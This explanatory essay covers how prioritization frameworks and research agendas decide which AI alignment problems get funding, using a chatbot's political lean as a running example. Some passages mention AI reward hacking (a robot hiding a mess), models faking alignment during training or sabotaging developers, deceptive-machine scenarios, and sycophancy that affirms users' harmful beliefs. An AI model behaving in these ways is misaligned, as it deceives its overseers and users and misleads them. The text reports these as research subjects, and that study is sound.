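# How harm-triage frameworks decide which AI alignment problems receive attention and funding

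## What is harm triage, and which rules for it are applied to AI?

Harm triage means deciding which harms to deal with first when nobody can deal with all of them. Such decisions are almost always necessary in artificial intelligence (AI), because money and researchers' time are limited. For example, a funder might have three proposals but only enough money for one. One team wants to study how to stop advanced AI systems from taking control away from people, an outcome that researchers call AI takeover. Another wants to test hiring software that turns down qualified candidates because of their race or sex. The third wants to measure and correct a slight political bias it has noticed in a popular chatbot. All three are problems of alignment, in the broad sense of making AI systems pursue the goals and values that people intend them to have. The funder needs some rule, stated or not, to choose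 between them.

"Harm triage" is a convenient name for a family of such rules, but it isn't an established term. Hospital staff triage patients when too many arrive at once, but people who sort AI harms usually call it prioritizing. For example, *AI Harmonics* (2025) presents a method for identifying the categories of AI harm that most need a regulator's attention, and the method's final step is called "harm prioritization". Much triage follows unwritten rules. A laboratory that has only ever hired people to study human extinction is in effect prioritizing that harm, even if nobody there could state the rule.

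Most of the rules use the same few properties of a harm. Scope is how many people or generations the harm affects, and severity is how badly it affects each of them. Probability is how likely the harm is to happen, and reversibility is how far it could be repaired afterwards.

The funder's proposals differ greatly on these measures. A takeover could have the widest scope and the greatest severity, and be irreversible, but people disagree enormously about its probability. Biased hiring software is a near-term harm, meaning one that AI systems already cause or could soon cause, like fraud or damage to users' mental health. It keeps particular people from getting jobs, but an employer can switch it off. The chatbot's lean may reach far more people than the hiring software does, though hardly any of them notice it. Nobody knows whether opinions that shifted over several years would shift back.

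So the funder needs a way to trade off these properties. The methods available in AI come mainly from the philosophy of human extinction, human rights practice and ordinary risk management.

### Bostrom's grid

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, measured the size of a risk by its scope, intensity and probability. He arranged the first two in a grid, with three levels of scope (personal, local and global) and two of intensity (endurable and terminal). A stolen car is personal and endurable, while a fatal car crash is personal and terminal. A recession in one country is local and endurable, and genocide is local and terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Bostrom used the term "existential risks" for those that are both global and terminal, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential.

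The division between the columns depends more on whether humanity can recover than on how much people suffer. Bostrom counted a "Nazi-style Reich lasting for a decade" as endurable on the global scale because humanity could eventually recover from it, though he added that endurable does not mean acceptable. "Intensity" in this first grid therefore includes reversibility.

In 2013 Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, redrew the grid with finer steps. Intensity became severity. "Terminal" gave way to "crushing", meaning death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life, and a new column took in harms that people barely notice. The lower rows now look like this:

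| Scope | Imperceptible | Endurable | Crushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Global warming by 0.01 °C | Thinning of the ozone layer | A short-lived global tyranny |
| Local | Congestion from one extra vehicle | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Personal | Loss of one hair | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |

Bostrom added two rows above these, one for harms that last for many generations and one for harms that affect all, or almost all, future generations. Existential risk sits in the top right corner, where the last row meets the crushing column. A passing tyranny has moved from endurable to crushing, because the duration of a harm to humanity now counts mainly toward its scope. The scope axis therefore combines two things that a funder might want to keep separate: the number of people alive today whom a harm reaches and the number of later generations it reaches.

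With probability held constant, risks become more serious toward the upper right of the grid. This ranks some pairs of harms but not others. Genocide is plainly worse than a recession or a single fatal crash, but the grid alone can't rank a hundredth of a degree of global warming against a fatal crash, because the warming affects more people while the crash harms its victims more severely. The funder faces the same problem comparing the chatbot's lean, which belongs near the warming on the grid, with the hiring software, which does more damage to fewer people.

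Bostrom assumes that value adds up, so that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it is lived. On those assumptions, the top row far outweighs everything else. Bostrom borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everybody. Parfit thought most people see the biggest difference between peace and the first war. He saw a much bigger one between the two wars, because only the second also prevents all later lives. From this Bostrom derives a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximize the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. A funder who follows it pays for the takeover research if that research has some real chance of helping.

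Someone who rejects either assumption need not accept maxipok. For example, a person who thinks we owe more to people alive now than to possible future people can accept the whole grid and still reject the rule.

Under this definition, an existential catastrophe can also be gradual. Bostrom's 2002 list of types includes "whimpers", in which a civilization gradually but irrevocably loses almost everything we value. The top right corner can therefore include both decisive risks, which strike in one event, and accumulative risks, in which smaller harms build up and interact until they cause a catastrophe.

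### The human rights test

Companies that face more harms than they can handle at once can use a different rule. The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011) tell a business to begin with the harms that are most severe, or that delay would make impossible to remedy. They judge severity by scale, scope and irremediable character, which a 2012 United Nations interpretive guide explains. Scale is the gravity of the harm, which is roughly what "severity" means elsewhere in this subject. Scope is the number of people affected. Irremediability is any limit on restoring those people to a situation at least as good as the one they were in before, and money counts only so far as it can do that.

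Any one of these alone can make a harm severe. Delay can also make a harm harder to undo. The guide gives the example of unfairly dismissed workers, who may have to move away to find other work if the company takes too long to reinstate them.

Severity is also relative, so a company compares its own harms with each other rather than with an outside standard. Once it has dealt with the worst, it must go on to the next, and so on down the list. The guide states that a harm low on the list still needs attention and may grow into something worse if nobody deals with it. This rule sets the order in which a company addresses its harms. Maxipok is instead a rule about where anyone who wants to benefit humanity should direct their effort, and a problem that ranks low under it may never be addressed.

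*A Human Rights-Based Approach to Impact Assessment*, by the responsible business consultancy BSR, recommends using the human rights method in AI assessments to judge how severe the effects are and what to act on first. BSR concedes that the method is more qualitative than quantitative and does not replace technical assessment.

The slight lean in the chatbot's answers could qualify as severe on scope alone, given enough users. But it would first have to count as a human rights harm, which is the harder test. Under the guide, a human rights harm must remove or reduce a person's ability to enjoy their rights, and it is not obvious that a slight lean does this to anyone in particular. Biased hiring software easily meets this test, since freedom from discrimination in employment is one of the basic rights on the United Nations' list.

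### Likelihood times consequence

*A New Typology of Risks* (Torres, 2015) defines a risk as the probability of an event multiplied by its consequences. Ordinary risk management uses this formula, which also underlies Bostrom's grid. Suppose one fault in an AI system has a one in a thousand chance of killing 2,000 people, and another has a one in two chance of killing ten. The expected deaths are 2 for the first fault (0.001 × 2,000) and 5 for the second (0.5 × 10), so a risk manager who goes by the product fixes the second fault first.

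A company that follows the United Nations guide would probably do the opposite. The guide contrasts its approach with standard risk management because, under the guide, a low probability alone cannot justify giving a severe potential harm less priority, although probability may help to set the order in some circumstances. The two rules can therefore rank the same pair of harms differently even when everyone accepts the same numbers.

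There are no agreed numbers for AI takeover. Bostrom argued in 2002 that ordinary risk management fails for existential risks because people learned to manage danger by trial and error, from repeated car accidents, epidemics and wars, and an existential catastrophe leaves nobody to learn from it. The probability that is multiplied by the harm is therefore a matter of judgment. Bostrom accepts this and recommends using the best subjective estimate available. A sceptic can reply that if the probability is a guess, the product is also a guess, and an enormous one because the harm is enormous. I think both are right about the arithmetic, since the product is only as reliable as the less reliable of the two numbers.

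Assessing severity also requires judgment. *AI Harmonics* ranks categories of harm by how concentrated they are across levels of severity, and each user defines those levels. The paper's ordering, given only as an illustration, places harm to artists and content creators lowest and harm to the general public highest, but another user could reverse it.

Organizations often add factors to the basic two. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a framework that weighs likelihood and scale alongside affected populations, duration, causality, the technology's contribution and the feasibility of mitigation, according to *Anthropic's New AI Harm Framework Invites Risk Nuance to Today's Models*, an article in the trade outlet Enterprise AI World. The company's much narrower *Responsible Scaling Policy* concentrates on the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most, and leaves other concerns to its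 usage policy and its research on societal impacts. Some frameworks and laws go further and set a severe-harm threshold, a minimum of deaths, injuries or money lost, and exclude harms below it entirely rather than ranking them low.

Feasibility, the last item in Anthropic's longer list, matters a good deal to a funder because the marginal return, meaning the good that the next dollar or hour would do, depends on more than the size of a problem. Many funders of AI safety work consider both by ranking problems on importance (how big they are), neglectedness (how little others spend on them) and tractability (how far extra effort would help).

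### How bad and how soon

People debating AI often reduce these distinctions to two labels that sound like opposites, "existential" and "near-term". A harm can be both, as an AI takeover next year would be, because "existential" describes how bad a harm is and "near-term" describes how soon it would happen.

The labels also refer to two groups of people. The AI safety community consists of researchers and funders who focus mainly on loss of control, misuse and catastrophe from advanced AI. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes the community's technical work as centered on robustness, alignment and long-term existential risk. The AI ethics community consists of researchers and advocates who focus mainly on fairness, accountability and social harm from deployed AI. Its members tend to ask whose values and interests a system's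 objective represents.

*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) divides the older distinction between "near-term" and "long-term" into four separate questions: whether the research concerns today's AI systems or much more advanced ones (capabilities), whether it concerns immediate or distant effects on society (impacts), whether those effects are well understood or speculative (certainty), and whether the researcher cares about effects of every size or chiefly about very large ones (extremity). The answer to each is a matter of degree.

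Writers confuse the questions without noticing. The policy researcher Miles Brundage defined near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by level of technology, as those that arise mostly when AI is far more advanced. Prunkl and Whittlestone also describe a dispute that involved this confusion. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never assumed it was imminent. They actually disagreed about how important and tractable it was to work on the problem at that point.

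For triage, the most useful distinction Prunkl and Whittlestone draw is between capabilities and impacts. Treating the two separately reveals a category that the usual labels hide, which is today's systems with lasting effects. They ask whether injustices from current algorithms could have long-lasting and irreversible consequences for inequality, and how applications that need large amounts of data are changing privacy norms in the longer run. They focused most of their own research on this category because others had neglected it.

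On their account, certainty and extremity are closer to motives. The funder Open Philanthropy said that, all else equal, it was more interested in developments that would "affect more people and more deeply", which refers to scope and severity. The machine learning researcher Andrew Ng, by contrast, compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. His point concerns certainty and whether anyone can do useful work on a problem so far off.

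The Mars comparison and the term "long-term" are both outdated. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) proposed dropping "long-term" because many estimates of the time left before AI could rival humanity for control had fallen from decades to single-digit years. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) similarly objects to "near-term" because bias and discrimination will continue for the foreseeable future, and the word makes people who work on them sound short-sighted.

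The chatbot's political lean belongs in the neglected corner, and two features make it awkward to triage. It is a diffuse harm, made of many small effects on many people, with no single event or victim standing out. Biased hiring software is different because it has an identifiable victim, the person who did not get the job. The political lean is also a value skew, a slight, consistent lean in an AI system's values or judgements, repeated across its users. Even if the lean is small in each answer, it does not cancel out over millions of conversations, as errors split evenly between left and right roughly would. A user who sees only their own conversations has little chance of spotting it.

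## How can a calculation rank one AI problem above another?

A funder with three proposals and money for one needs to know the marginal return of each, meaning how much the additional money would achieve. This depends on more than the size of the problem, because a terrible problem may already have thousands of people working on it, or nobody may know how to make progress. The marginal return can't be looked up, so people who compare problems work it out from importance, tractability and neglectedness, which are easier to estimate.

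### The formula

In the formula, importance is the good done for each share of the problem solved. Tractability is the share of the problem solved for each percentage increase in the resources devoted to it. Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources that an extra dollar brings about. Multiplying them gives the marginal return:

(good done / share solved) × (share solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar) = good done / extra dollar

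"Share solved" and "% increase in resources" each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so both cancel. This leaves the good done per extra dollar.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, created the original framework, according to 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers, developed it further with staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt (2016) set out the three ratios in a talk that compared doing good to mining for gold. He called the step "mathematically trivial" because it only introduces terms that cancel out, but argued that the parts are easier to interpret and measure than the whole.

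In an earlier essay, Cotton-Barratt tried to estimate the value of research into problems of unknown difficulty, and unintentionally arrived at a product of the same three factors. This let him quantify tractability, which had been the vaguest of the three. 80,000 Hours used to score tractability by impression. It now asks what share of a problem would be solved if the resources doubled, and *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* credits Cotton-Barratt's work in particular for help with the new version.

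### An example with invented numbers

Very few people try to solve the equation, according to *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)*, because exact numbers for tractability and neglectedness are usually unavailable. All the numbers in this example are invented to show how the equation behaves.

Let the whole value of the future be 100 units. Takeover has a 5% chance of destroying all of it, an expected loss of 5 units. The world spends $1,000 million a year on the problem, and doubling that spending would solve 5% of it. Value skew has a 90% chance of making the future permanently 1% worse, an expected loss of 0.9 units. The world spends $20 million a year on it, and doubling that spending would solve 2% of the problem.

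An extra $1 million raises spending on takeover by 0.1%, a thousandth of a doubling. If that achieves a thousandth as much as a full doubling, it solves 0.005% of a 5-unit problem, which is worth 0.00025 units. The same $1 million raises spending on skew by 5%, a twentieth of a doubling. By the same assumption, it solves 0.1% of a 0.9-unit problem, which is worth 0.0009 units. The extra $1 million is therefore worth 3.6 times as much when spent on skew, the smaller problem.

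Now suppose that people notice the skew after a while and correct it, which cuts the expected loss to 0.009 units. With everything else unchanged, takeover now ranks higher by about 28 to 1.

| | Takeover | Permanent skew | Correctable skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss (units) | 5 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| Yearly spending | $1,000 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Share solved by doubling | 5% | 2% | 2% |
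| Share solved by an extra $1 million | 0.005% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Return on an extra $1 million (units) | 0.00025 | 0.0009 | 0.000009 |

So the order depends on how likely a skew, once it happens, is to be permanent. With these numbers, skew research ranks higher if that chance is more than about 27%. A funder who puts it at 20% and one who puts it at 40% would fund different problems, even if they agreed about everything else in the table.

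Ranking by size alone would have given the wrong answer about permanent value skew. Takeover is between five and six times as big a problem in this example, but it receives fifty times the money. If the funder had first shortlisted problems with an expected loss of at least 1 unit, value skew, at 0.9, would have been left out, and nobody would have checked how little the world spends on it.

Cancer and tuberculosis show the same pattern. Cancer causes roughly eight times as many deaths as tuberculosis but gets about 100 times as much research funding, according to Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection*. Even so, Coefficient Giving now puts significantly more weight on importance than it did a decade ago, and somewhat less on tractability. It has found that very large problems can offer more chances to do good than easier but less consequential ones, and that a problem that looks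 hopeless in year two may become tractable by year five. This is a good reason to distrust estimates of tractability but a weak reason to ignore what others are spending, and in the example, spending puts skew ahead despite its lower tractability.

The result implies that the next grant should go to skew, even though takeover deserves far more money overall. Cotton-Barratt distinguishes marginal priority (where the next dollar should go) from absolute priority (how much the world should spend in total). *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* explains that progress grows with the logarithm of spending if a problem's importance and tractability stay the same as money comes in. Each doubling of the budget then buys the same amount of progress but costs twice as much as the last. On that assumption, skew would lose its lead once its budget reached $72 million a year, and the best way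 to divide the existing $1,020 million would be about $950 million for takeover and $70 million for skew.

### The case for putting existential risk first

A funder who follows Bostrom's maxipok rule can skip most of this arithmetic. The argument is that a delay in colonizing space loses only a small part of what a very long future could contain, while extinction loses all of it. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years (quoted in the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk*). He concluded that for standard utilitarians, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

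Stakes that large outweigh the other two factors. If takeover would destroy a million times as much as some other harm, it hardly matters that takeover research has fifty times the budget. But a permanent loss of 1% is astronomical too, since it is 1% of everything valuable that will ever exist. This is why skew could rank higher in the example. Anyone who defends maxipok has to show that such losses don't really occur.

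*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) rejects maxipok but sets out ways to defend it. One defense is that nearly all possible futures may be either close to worthless or extremely good, so the only thing that matters much is which kind we get. That could be true if any decent civilization eventually finds and fixes its moral mistakes, if value has a ceiling that most surviving civilizations almost reach, or if the best uses of resources are so good that everything else is nearly worthless by comparison. Another defense is that the effects of everything short of extinction, including dictatorships, wars and changes of values, eventually fade. If small early mistakes get fixed or fade, the skew belongs in the right-hand column of the table and takeover research ranks far higher.

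These arguments are serious, but each has a problem. A permanent dictator could take society anywhere between wonderful and terrible, and might learn what is right and not care. Groups with different values might divide up the resources of space, leaving the future with a middling fraction of its potential value. If everything washes out except the end of civilization, an AI takeover might have no permanent effect, because a civilization of AI systems would carry on after humans were gone. *Beyond Existential Risk* notes that someone who believed the washing-out claim would try to keep some civilization going and would not work on alignment at all.

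The paper also explains how values could last. Digital agents can copy themselves exactly, store backups and check that their goals haven't drifted, so advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely. *Beyond Existential Risk* rates this sort of lock-in as at least as likely as extinction this century. Its list of things that might permanently shape the future includes the values of the first AI systems to reach human-level capabilities. This gives the middle column of the table only limited support, because the lean in today's chatbot would have to survive into those later systems before it could be locked in.

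Maxipok can also recommend doing harm. In the paper's example, terrorists with advanced bioweapons create a 1% risk of human extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would lock in authoritarian controls and make the future 5% worse at all later times. On the 100-unit scale, the future is worth 99 units in expectation without the government (0.99 × 100) and 95 with it (1 × 95). Maxipok picks the government anyway. To show what has gone wrong, the paper splits the effect of an action into an existential impact and a trajectory impact:

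change in expected value = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

Pₓ is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe if people take the action, and P_b is the chance if they waste the money or time instead. Kₓ and K_b are how good the future would be in each case if no catastrophe happens. The world government has an existential impact of +1 unit (0.01 × 100) and a trajectory impact of −5 units (1 × −5), so it is 4 units worse than doing nothing. Takeover research works mainly through existential impact, while research on a slight but permanent skew works through trajectory impact, which maxipok leaves out.

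A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post on the same theme, objected that maxipok is a rule of thumb, so it can't be true or false, and that the question is whether nearly everyone who wants to benefit the world should adopt it. This is a fair defense of maxipok for someone who has to decide quickly, but it helps less when a funder has time to estimate both kinds of impact.

Instead of maxipok, the paper recommends working on any event where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. This rule still selects problems by size, but much smaller ones qualify. If good decisions could prevent the whole loss, the permanent skew would qualify at 0.9 units out of 100, but the correctable skew, at 0.009, would not.

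### Objections to ranking by expected value

Multiplying probabilities by stakes gives strange results when the stakes are large enough. Suppose the future holds a trillion lives. A one-in-a-billion chance of saving them all has an expected value of 1,000 lives, so by this method a funder should prefer it to saving 999 people for certain. If the future holds even more lives, the funder should accept an even smaller chance. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism.

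A takeover researcher can correctly reply that 5% is not a tiny probability, but the grant changes the probability by much less than that. In the worked example, $1 million lowers the chance of takeover by one in 400,000. Those odds are long but not absurd, since people wear seat belts even though a seat belt is less likely than that to save somebody's life on any single drive.

A more drastic reply is to cap how valuable the future can be, so that no outcome, however good, justifies a large sacrifice if its odds are slim enough. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that with such a cap, the best thing to do today could depend on how well life went in ancient societies or on other planets, which I doubt many funders would accept.

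Another worry is that the inputs are guesses. 80,000 Hours scores problems on a scale where every two points represent a tenfold difference, and it treats a gap of 3 points or fewer as a close call. On that scale, the permanent skew scores 1.1 points above takeover, and takeover scores 2.9 points above the correctable skew. Both gaps count as close, although the second is a ratio of 28 to 1. Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* reports that in 2016 the scores put AI risk more than a thousand times above health in developing countries. 80,000 Hours doesn't believe the largest gaps its method produces, which can reach 10,000 to 1.

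The ranking also depends on how broadly each problem is defined. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones, so that malaria looks more pressing than global health, and that someone with a motive could exploit this. Spending is also easy to miscount. If the funder in the example had overlooked another $180 million a year of work on value skew, the next million dollars would actually return 0.00009 units instead of 0.0009, and takeover would rank higher.

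Misjudging how hard a problem is affects its estimated return much less than misjudging its importance. Cotton-Barratt applied his earlier model to nuclear fusion, assuming that success would be worth $1,000 billion a year, that the world spends $5 billion a year on it, and that there is a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times what it is today. He divided the expected benefit by the yearly spending and by the natural logarithm of 100, which is about 4.6, and got a return of about $22 per dollar. If success took 10,000 times today's total instead, the logarithm would double and the return would halve, so a hundredfold error about difficulty changes the result only by a factor of two. An error about importance changes the return by the same factor as the error itself. For example, whether the skew is permanent changed its importance a hundredfold, and therefore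 its return a hundredfold.

80,000 Hours defends quantifying these judgments partly because it forces people to state their assumptions, and I think that defense holds here. Two funders who disagree about the chatbot can at least find out that they disagree about how permanent the harm would be.

*Against neglectedness* makes the more basic complaint that, since the middle terms cancel, one could just as well multiply and divide by the number of dragons in Westeros. That is true of the algebra, but people use spending because they can find out roughly what it is and because it often indicates how much easy work is left.

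The formula works best when returns diminish, meaning that people do the easiest and most useful work first, so each new dollar achieves less than the one before. But early researchers may spend years finding out what the easy work is, which makes later money more productive. Work on some problems also brings benefits only once it is finished. *Against neglectedness* gives friendly AI as a possible example, because a nearly finished solution might be worth almost nothing if any remaining flaw could be fatal.

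80,000 Hours can partly deal with this, because it counts a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same as a certainty of solving 10% of it. If doubling the takeover budget would solve 5% of the problem, that could mean a 5% chance of solving all of it. 80,000 Hours must still assume that early money raises that chance more than later money does. *Against neglectedness* argues that when work on a problem brings no benefit until the end, every resource contributed is equally valuable. If that is right, the $1,000 million already going to takeover research is no reason to send the next million elsewhere.

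People who care about justice may reject the whole method because it adds up the good done and ignores who receives it and who caused the harm. Someone who lost a job offer to biased hiring software has a complaint against the employer and the software's maker, and spending the money where it does more good would not resolve that complaint. The United Nations guide to business and human rights is closer to this view, since a company that has dealt with its worst harms must go on to address the rest.

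One reply is that duties come first and the formula covers only the money left over. An employer owes it to applicants to fix its software, whereas a foundation that has harmed nobody may spend its money where it does the most good. Another reply is that future people, who can't complain to anyone, also have claims. 80,000 Hours argues that society dramatically undervalues their interests. Neither reply will satisfy someone who thinks present victims should come before possible future ones, and more data about AI would not settle that disagreement.

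### Splitting a budget among moral outlooks

A funder who can't settle these arguments can split its money between the sides. Holden Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016) explains why Open Philanthropy, which he co-founded, puts substantial money behind each of several worldviews. A worldview, in his sense, is a set of highly debatable beliefs about facts, morality and how to handle uncertainty that favors a certain kind of giving. One might favor preventing global catastrophes, and another might favor helping the poorest people alive today.

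Karnofsky argued that dividing money among several worldviews can do more good than giving it all to the one that is probably the best guide, partly because returns diminish. He guessed that in a field such as risks from advanced AI, beyond a certain level, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose there are ten worldviews and ten equal portions of money, and one portion does 5 units of good under the best worldview and 1 unit under each of the others. Putting all ten portions into the best one does 10 units of good, while giving one portion to each does 14.

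Spreading the money across worldviews works only when they are roughly comparable. If the best worldview did 100 units of good with a single portion, concentrating the money on it would do 200 units and spreading it only 109. People who accept the astronomical-stakes argument see existential risk this way, and some of them think it right to focus on the far future even if there is a 99% chance that the argument is wrong. Karnofsky disagreed. He thought the plausible worldviews were roughly comparable once he allowed for his uncertainty about the whole method of calculating expected value.

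Karnofsky also had an argument for diversification that needs no common scale. People with different values could make a deal before any of them knows who will end up rich. They might agree that whoever does will put some money into everybody's favorite causes, up to the point where returns diminish. Judged by the rich person's own values, this would sacrifice about half the good the money could have done, but everyone else would be far better off. Karnofsky recommended diversification only to relatively large funders. He didn't think it made sense for someone giving $100,000 a year, or for anyone highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest.

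*Worldview Diversification*, the current explanation from the funder Coefficient Giving, rests mainly on the idea that some values can't be measured on a shared scale. Coefficient Giving generally divides money according to how credible it finds each worldview, without a precise formula, and accepts that this won't maximize impact by any single standard. Its four worldviews concern global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and the inclusion of animals.

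None of the four budgets centers on rights or fairness, so research on biased hiring software doesn't clearly fit any of them. The chatbot's lean doesn't fit easily either, because it looks too slight for the catastrophe budget and may be too hard to measure for the health and wellbeing budget, which generally favors measurable gains. Research on the lean would have the best chance of funding if there were evidence that the lean could become permanent.

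## How did these rankings shape what alignment researchers study?

Funders mostly choose among proposals researchers have already written, and researchers tend to write them with somebody's list of important problems in mind. These lists, known as research agendas, rank problems mainly by leaving some out. The chatbot's slight political lean is a good test of an agenda because it isn't obviously catastrophic and doesn't obviously wrong anyone in particular.

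### From superintelligence to a cleaning robot

Alignment research began with the fear of extinction. Roytburg and Miller trace it to Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that any superintelligence built with current methods would be uncontrollable and kill everyone. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose technical agenda in the mid-2010s consisted largely of mathematical questions about idealized agents, such as how a machine should reason when it is uncertain about logic itself. The institute wanted answers before anyone built a machine smarter than people, so its agenda included little about faults in software already on sale.

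In 2016 a group from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley chose problems differently. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set aside the extreme scenarios, which they thought led to needless speculation. They looked for problems that were "ready for experimentation today" and relevant to the most advanced systems. Their subject was accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behavior by badly designed machine learning systems, and they picked five kinds, which they illustrated with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

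- **Negative side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean.
- **Reward hacking:** it covers up a mess so that it no longer sees one.
- **Scalable oversight:** it has to tell stray candy wrappers from stray cellphones, but can't keep asking people what they have lost.
- **Safe exploration:** it tries out a new mopping technique on an electrical outlet.
- **Distributional shift:** it takes habits it learned in an office onto a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

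Roytburg and Miller connect three of these to the older fears. They link side effects to Bostrom's story of a machine that makes paperclips at the expense of everything else, reward hacking to Yudkowsky's scenarios of deceptive machines, and scalable oversight to the difficulty of supervising a superintelligence. Fear of extinction still influenced which problems researchers chose, but they now also had to be able to run experiments on a problem.

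Amodei and colleagues left biased hiring software to others. They wrote that they strongly supported work on fairness, privacy, economics and policy, but that their paper was about something else. They worried less about systems like the chatbot because they thought that systems which only give people recommendations usually have limited potential to cause harm, compared with systems that control, say, an industrial process. That is fair for a single conversation, but it ignores how many people a chatbot can affect.

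### Tracing research to existential risk

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) made extinction the explicit standard again. Their guide to analyzing how research affects existential risk includes a worksheet that researchers can fill in for their own safety papers. They also told researchers to rank problems by importance, neglectedness and tractability, and listed signs of each. A problem is more important if it is an existential risk and affects many of the ways a catastrophe could happen. It is more likely to be neglected if it involves diffuse side effects on other people, or values such as equality that markets tend to ignore, or if colleagues don't think it respectable. It is more likely to be tractable if researchers are making progress on benchmarks for it (standard tests that give models a score).

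The chatbot's lean does better under this rule than one might expect, partly because it is diffuse, which is a sign of neglect. The guide's eight hazards also include "eroded epistemics", in which misinformation or persuasive AI makes humanity less rational, and "value lock-in", in which technology perpetuates the values of one powerful group. Hendrycks and Mazeika warn against demanding a direct line from a project to a disaster, because accidents in complex systems usually have several indirect causes. A researcher could therefore fill in the worksheet honestly for the lean, but only by treating it as a step toward catastrophe. The worksheet would have hardly any place for a lean that made millions of people's political judgment a little worse for twenty years and then disappeared.

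The guide also gives a reason never to consider an existential problem finished. Engineers measure reliability in "nines", so a system that works 99% of the time has two nines and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. If humanity had a 99% chance of surviving each century, it would last about 100 centuries on average, and with a third nine it would last about 1,000. Hendrycks and Mazeika conclude that adding nines doesn't bring steeply diminishing returns, whereas many ordinary risks become acceptable once they are small enough. But the returns do diminish if each nine takes more than about ten times the resources of the last.

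### What the current lists include

In 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research, with about $40 million to spend. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) describes two scenarios behind the choice of areas. In one, AI agents of roughly human ability develop goals that nobody gave them. In the other, AI becomes far more capable than people, and today's safety techniques stop working. The eight areas marked as favorites include testing whether a model could sabotage its developers and studying models that pretend to be aligned during training. None of the 21 areas covers AI's effects on society. Open Philanthropy said the list leaned toward subjects its grant evaluators knew and wasn't meant as an objective ranking.

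Two of the other areas come close to covering the chatbot's political lean. One concerns whether models have stable values, but Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the detailed guide for applicants, favors research on whether it makes sense to talk about a model's goals at all over research on what goals a particular model has. Measuring one chatbot's politics would fall into the less favored group. The other area concerns models that learn to exploit the mistakes of the people who rate their answers. This could include sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, although Open Philanthropy was most interested in cases where raters approve of egregiously bad answers.

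The first of Open Philanthropy's favorite areas covers misbehavior that developers have tried to prevent. Open Philanthropy wanted clear violations of a developer's rules and was less interested in cases where the right behavior is uncertain. This makes sense if the aim is to find out whether developers can make a model follow rules at all. It also puts research on political lean at a disadvantage, since people disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

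The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, says in *Our Research Agenda* that it gives priority to risks that could cause "severe and widespread harm" or threaten national security. It also considers whether the most advanced AI makes a risk worse and whether a government body is best placed to deal with it. Its six research subjects are broader than the first criterion suggests. One is societal resilience, which includes overreliance on AI and disruption to the labor market. Another is human influence, which includes "imperceptible influence" on people's thoughts and behavior.

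However, in the UK Parliament's *Letter AI Security Institute* (2025), the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told a select committee that the renamed institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which others were addressing. eWeek called this a significant departure from the 2023 mandate, which had included social harms. The government disagreed, saying in a written statement to Parliament that the new name reflected what the institute had always focused on. Either way, a researcher who called the chatbot's lean "bias" would be outside the institute's focus, but might be inside it if they called the lean "imperceptible influence". Even that description is a loose fit, because the agenda defines such influence as manipulation for commercial or political ends, and the lean may be an accident.

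More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the newest of these lists, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It aims to record points of broad agreement about technical research on general-purpose AI and leaves out policy research. It builds on the first edition, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which combined earlier lists, including those of the UK institute, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A problem that most of those organizations had passed over was therefore unlikely to be included.

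Even so, the 2026 edition gives social effects a good deal of space. After a year of growing misuse and malfunctions, it added societal resilience as a fourth pillar, beside risk assessment, development and control. It lists sycophancy under mental health and consumer protection, because models have affirmed vulnerable users' harmful beliefs. It also calls the study of AI's effects on society "greatly under-emphasized" and suggests polarization as one subject for real-world studies. But it sorts its priorities into seven policy areas, and none of them is about the political or moral lean of AI systems.

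Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, focuses on misalignment that appears when a model is used in situations unlike its training. This is nearly the opposite of a bias that appears in every conversation.

| Agenda | Main criterion | Value skew | Sycophancy | Effects on society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
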